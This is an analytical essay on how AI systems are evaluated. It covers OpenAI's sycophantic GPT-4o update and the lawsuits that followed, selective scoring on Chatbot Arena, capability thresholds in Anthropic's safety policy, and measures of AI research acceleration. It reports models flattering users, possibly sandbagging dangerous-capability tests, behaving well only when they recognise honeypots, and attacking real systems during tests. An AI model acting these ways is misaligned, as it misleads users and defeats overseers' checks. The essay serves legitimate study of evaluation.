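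A good doctor would have asked for the missing information, even though its absence looks like the user's failure. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* also cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that current models have enough medical knowledge but fall short in reasoning about what a patient has not disclosed. Better models could fix much of this problem. MAI-DxO chooses its questions well when the answers are reliable, and PreA's patients were evidently willing to answer questions. A licensing exam would not reveal the improvement, because its questions already contain the relevant details.

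The loss after the model makes a good suggestion is harder to fix. The models named a relevant condition in about 69% of the Oxford conversations, but users named one in at most 34.5% of their answers, so they kept about half of the good suggestions. At that rate, even with a model that named a relevant condition in every conversation, users would have reached only about 50%, barely better than the control group. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since a better model would also make fewer wrong suggestions for users to pick.

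Trained clinicians also struggled with this step. In Kenya, an expert panel rated about 92% of 1,000 sampled red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of them. The panel thought most of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. In Nigeria, health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

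Clinicians can also trust a model too much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 decisions about skin conditions with a model's help. The researchers did not tell them in advance that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. The model's help made the physicians more accurate overall, but it also led some to rely on wrong answers. The researchers drew the questions from a pool on which the model was right about 86% of the time. A more accurate model would give physicians fewer wrong answers, but they would still have to recognize the ones that remained.

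## Chatbot scores built on user preference

Doctors agreed on the right answers to the Oxford scenarios before anyone used a chatbot. Most conversations with chatbots involve questions without an agreed right answer, such as "should I quit my job?", so developers also ask users which replies they like. The resulting scores are cheap to collect and measure something that matters, but people can like a reply that harms them. In April 2025 OpenAI trusted such scores and released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. On the best-known public leaderboard, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, some developers tested many versions in private and published only the result they liked best.

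### The GPT-4o update

In spring 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI regularly updated the personality of GPT-4o, one of its models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains these updates. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them with several reward signals, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's document on how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

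The result depends on how much each signal counts. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the honest reply wins by 7.2 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.4, and training pushes the model toward flattery.

OpenAI thinks something like this happened with its April update, which combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory from earlier chats, and a new reward signal made from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial in its own test, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that "single-mindedly" pursues human approval.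 OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the thumbs signal is a likely but unproven cause.

OpenAI ran its usual checks on the update before release. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users, and the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They worried mostly about tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

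OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few experts had a bad feeling about it. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call". There was some reason to release it, since a company that dropped every update some tester disliked would seldom release anything. But OpenAI could have investigated the experts' unease first, for example by giving the model a few hundred bad plans and false beliefs and counting how many it praised.

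The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

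### What the tests measured

None of OpenAI's release tests tracked sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made that work part of the release process. Its safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone seeking help with a weapon. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about suicide and health. A sycophantic chatbot mainly endangers ordinary users who are talking about their own lives.

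The A/B test came closest to real use, but one of its measures was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that OpenAI had just added to training. A model trained to earn approval will usually do well on a test that counts approval, so the good result confirmed that the training had worked but gave little evidence about whether it had been a good idea.

Approval is also a poor guide to harm that builds up slowly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Suppose the old version questions a user's mistaken belief in one reply out of five, and the new version does so in one out of twenty. Both versions usually let the mistake pass in a single exchange, so someone comparing two replies would rarely notice a difference.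 If replies are independent, the chance that ten replies contain no objection is 11% (0.8¹⁰) with the old version and 60% (0.95¹⁰) with the new one.

In practice, a chatbot's next reply depends partly on what it has already agreed with, and memory can carry that agreement into later conversations. This dependence probably makes matters worse. OpenAI says memory has made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

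Small trials also miss rare harms. If an update seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 20,000 people would include about two cases, and those two people might well have pressed thumbs-up. At the same rate, the update would harm 50,000 of 500 million users.

Slow harm explains only part of the failure. OpenAI recognized the problem within about two days of the full release, so much of the flattery must have been obvious in ordinary conversations. A simple test of single replies would probably have caught it. But a model that agreed only slightly too often could pass that test and still mislead some people over several months.

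### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behavior problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good, the opposite of what it did in April. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

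The company also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus. This may be the most important admission in either account, because an agreeable tone that is a minor nuisance when someone wants a recipe can be dangerous when someone is deciding whether to leave a marriage.

One of the changes OpenAI promised was to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should catch flattery that people tire of after a week, but someone who quits a good job on a chatbot's encouragement may stay happy with the chatbot for a long time. Usage is no better a measure, because people who become dependent on a chatbot use it more. Finding this kind of harm would require asking users how their lives are going, or having someone other than the user read a sample of long conversations.

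### The lawsuits

Since then, families, states and other plaintiffs have sued OpenAI over harms they attribute to ChatGPT, and many of them cite sycophancy. In November 2025 two advocacy groups filed seven suits in California. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". This claim is much broader than what OpenAI has admitted in its two accounts. The company described unease about one update, which it released almost a year after launching GPT-4o in May 2024 and withdrew within days.

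In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It alleges that constant affirmation makes users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and pressures them into buying subscriptions (Quartz, 2026). The complaint quotes OpenAI's statement about the April 2025 update, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. PPC Land also cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, which found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This is weak evidence of sycophancy without knowing what people asked, because "yes" is often the right answer.

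The same month, 42 state attorneys general sent OpenAI a subpoena covering sycophancy and other subjects. Uko, in Tom's Hardware, describes the subpoena as a way to gather information, not a finding of wrongdoing. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe without good grounds, especially to parents. The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They present sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI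 manipulates users to keep them engaged. The states coordinated their suits and share lawyers, and the complaints contain long identical passages, so they do not amount to eight independent investigations.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that the company had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. OpenAI also said that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). A few teenagers could still be using it very heavily. If 98% of teenagers spent 10 minutes a day and 2% spent four hours, the average would be 14.6 minutes.

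Texas sued OpenAI on October 23, alleging that its chatbot often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). California sued in November. Its attorney general accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

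These are all allegations. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that at the start of December 2026, families were still waiting for a San Francisco court to decide whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible. One plaintiff, Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told KQED that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that a person with his character was bound to suffer, and that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. If his account is right, a reviewer who saw only one of those replies might not have found it alarming.

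A ruling for the states would not necessarily settle whether sycophancy caused these harms. Consumer protection law is largely about whether a company misled its customers, so OpenAI could lose on that point even if the court never decides what the chatbot did to any particular person.

### How votes become a ranking

OpenAI used its approval scores mainly to make its own decision, but developers also use such scores to impress other people. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard with academic origins, opened in 2023. Anyone can type a prompt, compare replies from two anonymous models, and vote for one or declare a tie. The votes determine the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the de facto standard for comparing such models, with enormous influence on the press and the industry.

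Simply counting wins would reward a model for facing weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. Each chatbot has a score R, and on the usual scale the chance that A beats B, leaving ties aside, is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal scores each win half the votes. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the votes, and one with a 20-point lead only about 53%. The operator calculates the scores that best fit all the votes, and can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of comparisons with other models connects them.

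The method assumes that the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance and that preferences are consistent, so if model A beats B and B beats C, A should also beat C. It also needs enough head-to-head comparisons to connect the models. Singh and colleagues found that the Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models without notice, while its official list of retired models included only 47. Removing so many can make comparisons between old and new models less reliable, because they may have few opponents in common.

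### The best of 27

Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million votes with data they collected from the site between January and March 2025. They found that the Arena allowed certain developers to test many unreleased variants at once under false names, without having to publish the scores. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and think only some developers knew they could do this.

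A developer with 27 scores can publish the highest, much as banks could shop for credit ratings. The highest score will usually be too high even if the variants are equally good. Every score contains some luck, because it depends on which users voted and what they asked, and the standard error measures the typical size of that luck. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of n scores exceeds the true level by an average of

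∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

standard errors, where φ(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance of a draw below x. For n = 27 this comes to 2.0. Any one variant has only a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high, but the chance that at least one of 27 does so is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 46%.

An experiment by Singh and colleagues gives an idea of what this means in points. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, without telling the operator that they were the same. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with margins of roughly 21 points either way. If those are 95% margins, the standard error is about 11 points, which gives:

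| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |

A model with a 22-point lead would win only about 53% of votes, but a lead that size can noticeably change its rank when many models have similar scores. Four other models ranked between the two identical copies, which were 17 points apart. That gap is an ordinary result of chance and doesn't imply a problem with the votes, but the distinctions in the ranking were finer than the data could support.

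The 22 points are an estimate of how much luck could raise a score. They don't measure Meta's actual advantage, because Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's variants. They also simulated variants that differed in quality and found larger gains, but the paper is inconsistent about the size of those gains. It gives about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

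This kind of luck would largely disappear if the operator discarded the votes from private testing and scored the chosen variant on new ones, but real differences between variants would remain. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger Aya model that had done about equally well in Cohere's own tests. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. Choosing the better of two versions is a normal part of product development, and a developer who releases that version arguably gives users something they prefer. But the Arena did not guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was the one the public could use.

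Private testing also gives a developer more of the prompts that Arena users type. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gains on other tasks were limited. A developer could therefore climb the ranking without making its model much better in general, though the experiment does not show that any company did so.

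Singh and colleagues disclosed that most of them worked at Cohere or its research lab, and that Cohere competes on the Arena. Their study grew out of a complaint they made to the organizers in November 2024 that the Arena was showing one of their models to too few users. The following month the organizers published a policy that promised a consistent sampling rate for all models, and the researchers believe their questions partly prompted it. In early 2025 they still found that some Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the figure for Reka, a small start-up, never exceeded 3.3%. New models need votes quickly, which could justify some of this difference, but the researchers thought the rates did not fit that explanation.

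"The Leaderboard Illusion" accepts that developers have valid reasons to test in private. It recommends publishing every score, including those of private variants, and capping the number of variants a developer can test at once, perhaps at three. By the calculation above, limiting a developer to three equally good variants in total would reduce the average benefit of luck from 22 points to 9. A cap on simultaneous tests would do less, because the developer could test three more the next month. If every score were published, readers could correct for luck themselves.

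### Trusting a score and choosing one

OpenAI had no reason to deceive itself about the April update, since an accurate warning would have spared it the embarrassment of publicly withdrawing the update within days. It mistakenly read too much into users' approval. By contrast, a developer that picks the best of 27 Arena scores may know well that the score makes its model look better than it is. Readers of the leaderboard are misled because they don't know about the other 26 scores.

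The remedies therefore differ. Full disclosure would fix most of the selection problem, but it would not have helped OpenAI, which could already see all its own results. OpenAI needed a test that measured something other than approval, though such a test would not stop a developer from hiding its worst scores.

The two problems can reinforce each other. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a paper by skeptics of AI, argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive a model is to typical users on typical queries, not how well it does long, consequential tasks. "Persuasive" is too dismissive, because users can also vote for code that runs or a fact they know to be right. But the criticism of short exchanges applies equally to OpenAI's trial. If flattery wins votes, a developer that keeps whichever variant scores best will tend to keep a flattering one, even if nobody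 there wanted it. Suppose flattery raises a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 55%. That is worth about 35 points on the Arena's scale, more than the average gain from luck when testing 27 variants. New votes would remove the gain from luck, but the model would keep the 35 points from flattery.

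## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

OpenAI used approval scores to help decide whether to release one ChatGPT update. AI companies use capability evaluations for more serious decisions, such as how strongly to safeguard a model that might help someone build a weapon. In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy linking such evaluations to safeguards. Another 11 companies have since adopted similar policies, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organization GovAI.

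### From threat to release

The process starts with a threat. In one scenario from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, use a model to make and deploy a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

Evaluators look for the steps where novices would normally get stuck and write harmless tasks that need similar knowledge. They might give the tasks to two groups of novices, one with the model and one with only a search engine. Evaluators try to elicit the model's best performance before they trust a poor result.

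The company then compares the results with a capability threshold. Anthropic's threshold for this scenario is that the model can "significantly help" such people. No particular score corresponds to this threshold. Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so its experts have to argue that it has or hasn't.

Above this threshold, Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to screen conversations for dangerous content. It exempts only trusted users from this screening and pays outsiders to find ways around it. It also protects the model's weights, the files of numbers needed to run a copy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead.

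By then many uncertain results have become a yes or a no, much as a credit rating settled whether a fund could buy a bond. The tests behind that answer usually hold several conditions fixed:

| Condition | In a typical test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Whatever the evaluators supply | Anything users connect, including tools invented later |
| Number of copies | One or a few | Possibly thousands at once |
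| Users | Evaluators or a small group of volunteers | Anyone with access, from children to criminals |
| Safeguards | Often removed, to expose the ability | Present, but users keep trying to get around them |
| Use inside the company | Usually not part of the test | Staff may rely on the model long before its release |
| Other models | The model works alone | One model may plan the work and others carry it out |

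Running many copies of a model can produce a success that testing missed. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. It has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of failing all 100 attempts in a test, in which case evaluators could truthfully report that it never succeeded. Someone who ran 500 copies once each would have a 99% chance of at least one success. They would still have to recognize the success, which is easy if the task is breaking into a computer and much harder if it is designing something they can't test.

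### The argument from inability

Companies have good reason to test the model first and ask about its use later. If a model cannot do something dangerous under any conditions, it doesn't matter who uses it or how. Testing is also more practical, because a single team can test a model before release without having to guess what users will want from it, while no company could check millions of uses one by one.

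Barnett and Thiergart point out that, to rule out misuse, evaluators only have to be better than attackers at drawing out a model's dangerous abilities; they don't have to find everything it could do. They can test a version without safety training or train the model further on the dangerous skill, and attackers can do neither unless they steal the weights. Evaluators can realistically beat amateurs this way, but they may not match a government with its own specialists. Such a government might have little use for a model no better than its own experts, though this reassurance disappears as models improve.

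The argument depends mostly on the phrase "under any conditions," and no test can try every condition. This hardly matters when a model fails by a wide margin, but near the threshold, a new tool or a few hundred more attempts could change the result.

Once a model succeeds, the argument no longer applies. The risk then depends on how the model is used: how many people try to misuse it, how often the safeguards stop them, and what else they would need to cause harm.

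Anthropic has already gone some way in this direction. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still begins the case about misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. But most of its other claims concern how the models tend to behave and whether the company would catch and limit any harm.

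The misalignment threshold also depends on how an AI system is used. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity for subterfuge. The same model could meet the threshold when it helps train its successor inside an AI company but not when it answers questions about deliveries.

Thresholds also have to give warning in time. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that milder abilities will reliably appear before dangerous ones, because a single advance in training or scaffolding could produce both at once. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

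### Models that anyone can download

A company that keeps its weights private can respond to problems it discovers after release by monitoring what users type, quickly tightening its safeguards, or withdrawing the model. A developer that publishes the weights loses these options, because anyone with enough computing power can run the model privately, train away its refusals, and connect it to whatever they like. Barnett and Thiergart note that attackers are then in essentially the same position as the evaluators.

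A test of an open model has to remain valid for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Better scaffolding alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's hacking score from 5% to 71%. If the weights had been public, anyone with a copy could have gotten the same increase as soon as someone published the scaffolding, and the developer could not have stopped them.

The developer of an open model must largely test the model apart from its use, and it needs a much wider safety margin than a developer that can reverse a release. Other people can still evaluate particular uses, though nobody will evaluate the ones that people keep secret. A hospital that installs an open model knows its own staff, tools and safeguards, and independent researchers can examine the weights without permission.

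### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy could in principle have stopped it from training or releasing a model that crossed a threshold. The company described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. It removed this language in version 3.0, released on February 24. It kept its existing safeguards but turned some stronger ones into recommendations for the whole industry, such as security good enough to stop a government from stealing a model's weights.

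Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy was that the risk depends on what every developer does. If it paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy gave it a perverse incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. JPMorgan's investment office had much the same incentive to welcome a model that halved its measured risk.

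Williams and Freund accept that the collective problem is real, but they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible signal, because a company would stop selling its best product only if it believed the danger was serious. Publishing a worrying report while continuing to sell the product will attract much less attention. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

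They were less alarmed than some other critics because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. An escape clause had already let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protection. On balance, they preferred honesty about these limits to a promise that nobody would keep. But some people had thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them.

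### Is AI doubling the pace of research?

One threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could bring all the other dangers sooner. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026, the company meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically. For the second condition, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it had seen before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling.

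This is closer to evaluating how models are used than to testing a model, because it measures what happens when a particular institution relies on its models for a particular job.

Doubling the rate of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' output. In the policy's illustration, computing power triples in a normal year and better algorithms bring another threefold gain, for a ninefold gain overall. Two years of such progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to contribute a 27-fold gain, which normally takes three years.

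Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' labor and computing power for experiments:

progress = √(labor × computing power)

With the same computing power, tripling progress takes 9 times the labor. Cotra estimates that AI would have to multiply labor by 4 to 9 to double overall progress, and perhaps by 10 to sustain that pace, because the easy ideas run out sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times faster. So employees could work 12 times faster while the company progresses only twice as fast. Testing how quickly the model helps one person finish a task would be a very misleading way to measure how much it speeds up the company.

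Anthropic assessed this threshold in its August risk report, which also revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less firm. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

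METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This is surely right, because a difference of 0.03 is meaningless in an estimate this uncertain, and the policy covers what the company expects as well as what it has observed. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which METR treats as an early warning.

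METR also investigated the pace of research directly between August 12 and October 29, examining benchmark scores, computing budgets and staffing data, and interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

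The public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a Korean summary of the assessment, reports that Anthropic's scores on the index had been rising by 15 points a year and then began rising by 29. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

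Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That reason is a serious one for anyone worried about a race between AI companies, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of the material Anthropic needed to withhold for safety. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

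### A threshold met on expectation

In early November, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the research threshold. On November 10 it amended the filing again to say it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. In an assessment dated November 9, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it called that conclusion uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

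Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally and had not seen the redacted material, thinks the observed evidence already put Anthropic past the threshold. The policy's wording supports this view if METR's central estimate is right. If the estimate were 1.4, Anthropic's caution about what it had observed would look reasonable. But a company that waits until it can observe a doubling learns about the danger late. At double the pace, the six months that can pass between risk reports bring as much progress as a year did before. Acting on expectation is therefore a sensible feature of the policy.

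The declaration has limited consequences. Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyze logs of all its critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically, and have at least one disinterested outside expert review its risk reports. It only recommends, for the industry as a whole, that a developer at this threshold make a strong argument that its models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model above the threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That condition will be hard to meet when several companies are close in capability.

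The wording also leaves a gap. A heavily redacted report must receive a full outside review when it covers a model that has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic has now met the threshold without saying that any existing model has crossed it.

The November statement partly supports Anthropic's defense of its February change. Nine months after Anthropic reduced the consequences of declaring that it had reached the threshold, it made that declaration. A company that only wanted to avoid the threshold could have kept citing estimates just below two. But we don't know what Anthropic would have done under the old policy, and other pressures had changed. METR had published its findings five days earlier, and a company selling shares can face lawsuits if it misleads investors. The February change also made the declaration easier to ignore, because Anthropic didn't have to stop anything after making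 it.

### When the test changes the behavior

AIG's default model produced the same output however people planned to use the result, but a language model might not. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model could recognize a test for a dangerous skill, such as hacking, and deliberately do badly on it. Its developer might then apply safeguards that are too weak.

Suppose a company gives a model the same set of coding tasks twice. The model completes 20% of them when the company describes them as ordinary product work, and 12% when it calls them a test of dangerous abilities. If the threshold is 15%, the model exceeds it only when the tasks are described as product work.

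A company that used only the second description would miss the gap unless its staff noticed the model doing better in everyday work. Companies should therefore treat their own use of a model as a source of evidence, not just as something to permit after testing.

Tests of how a model tends to behave have the same weakness. Some evaluators use honeypots, which are scenarios where a model could apparently cause harm without anyone noticing. If the model tries to cause harm, the test has revealed a problem, but a model that behaves well may have recognized the test. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing.

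Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes no tests, the chance that 1,000 test runs show no misbehavior is about 1 in 23,000. If it recognizes 90% of them, its rate of misbehavior in testing falls to 0.1%, and that chance rises to 37%. Good behavior in a test is therefore weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere if the model recognizes the test, though recognition doesn't prove that it would behave worse elsewhere.

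Evaluators can respond with more realistic tests and further training. Barnett and Thiergart think training could force a model to reveal skills that humans can demonstrate, such as exploiting known software flaws. It would not work for an ability that no human has, because nobody could supply the training examples. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as one limitation of its argument that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

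### Who runs the tests, and who acts on them

Anthropic designs many of its own tests, pays for them, writes the risk report, chooses what to redact and decides how to respond to the results. Williams and Freund call this grading its own homework. As some checks on this, the policy shows the full report to at least 200 employees, lets staff report violations anonymously and bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, must approve them and can request a review itself.

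According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its study of research speed, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic decided what it could access. The Korean summary reports that partway through the study, Anthropic dropped a check on how it allocated computing power, although the contract had included it.

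The terms of such reviews vary a good deal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review entirely. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Earlier that year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside the companies. METR found no important redactions beyond those it noted. An evaluator that hopes to be given access again has a reason to soften its criticism. METR's criticism of the August report suggests it resisted this pressure, at least in that case.

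The pressure on AI companies can also push test results up. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that frightening results suit developers as well as the press, because a model that can do something dangerous must be very capable. The doubling of research speed is a warning in Anthropic's safety policy, but it could also be a reason to buy the company's shares. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. A bank choosing a risk model nearly always wants a lower number, whereas an AI company may want a high number for ability and a low one for danger, even when both come from the same test.

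Leicht also worries that each time a company publishes an alarming score and releases the model anyway, people get more used to ignoring such scores. If no harm follows, critics can say that the evaluators raised a false alarm, even if the evaluators had warned only about future models.

Capability thresholds resemble pre-2008 credit ratings in some respects. Anthropic chooses its outside reviewers, as the bank arranging a CDO chose its rating agencies. In both cases, many people relied on a grade or threshold without being able to check the basis for it, and the line between two categories gave someone a reason to care more about which side they were on than about the risk itself.

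Unlike the rating agencies, METR earned no fee that a more lenient rival could have taken, and few outside groups get enough access for a company to choose the most lenient. Most capability evaluations are also a company's tests of its own product, which makes them more like a bank's internal risk models than like ratings. The biggest difference is that nobody can check a catastrophe threshold against a record of outcomes. Rating agencies graded thousands of securities, and within a few years researchers could count how many had defaulted and compare the grades with S&P's own model. METR could compare Anthropic's private estimate with its public one only because Anthropic let it see both.

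## Cybersecurity tests of AI that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies and a British government institute found that models had attacked real organizations during capability evaluations, which are supposed to do no damage.

The tests at Anthropic and the institute were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. As in other capability evaluations, testers usually turn off the filters that stop customers from misusing the model. This is reasonable if the model can reach only the practice network.

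### Connected by mistake

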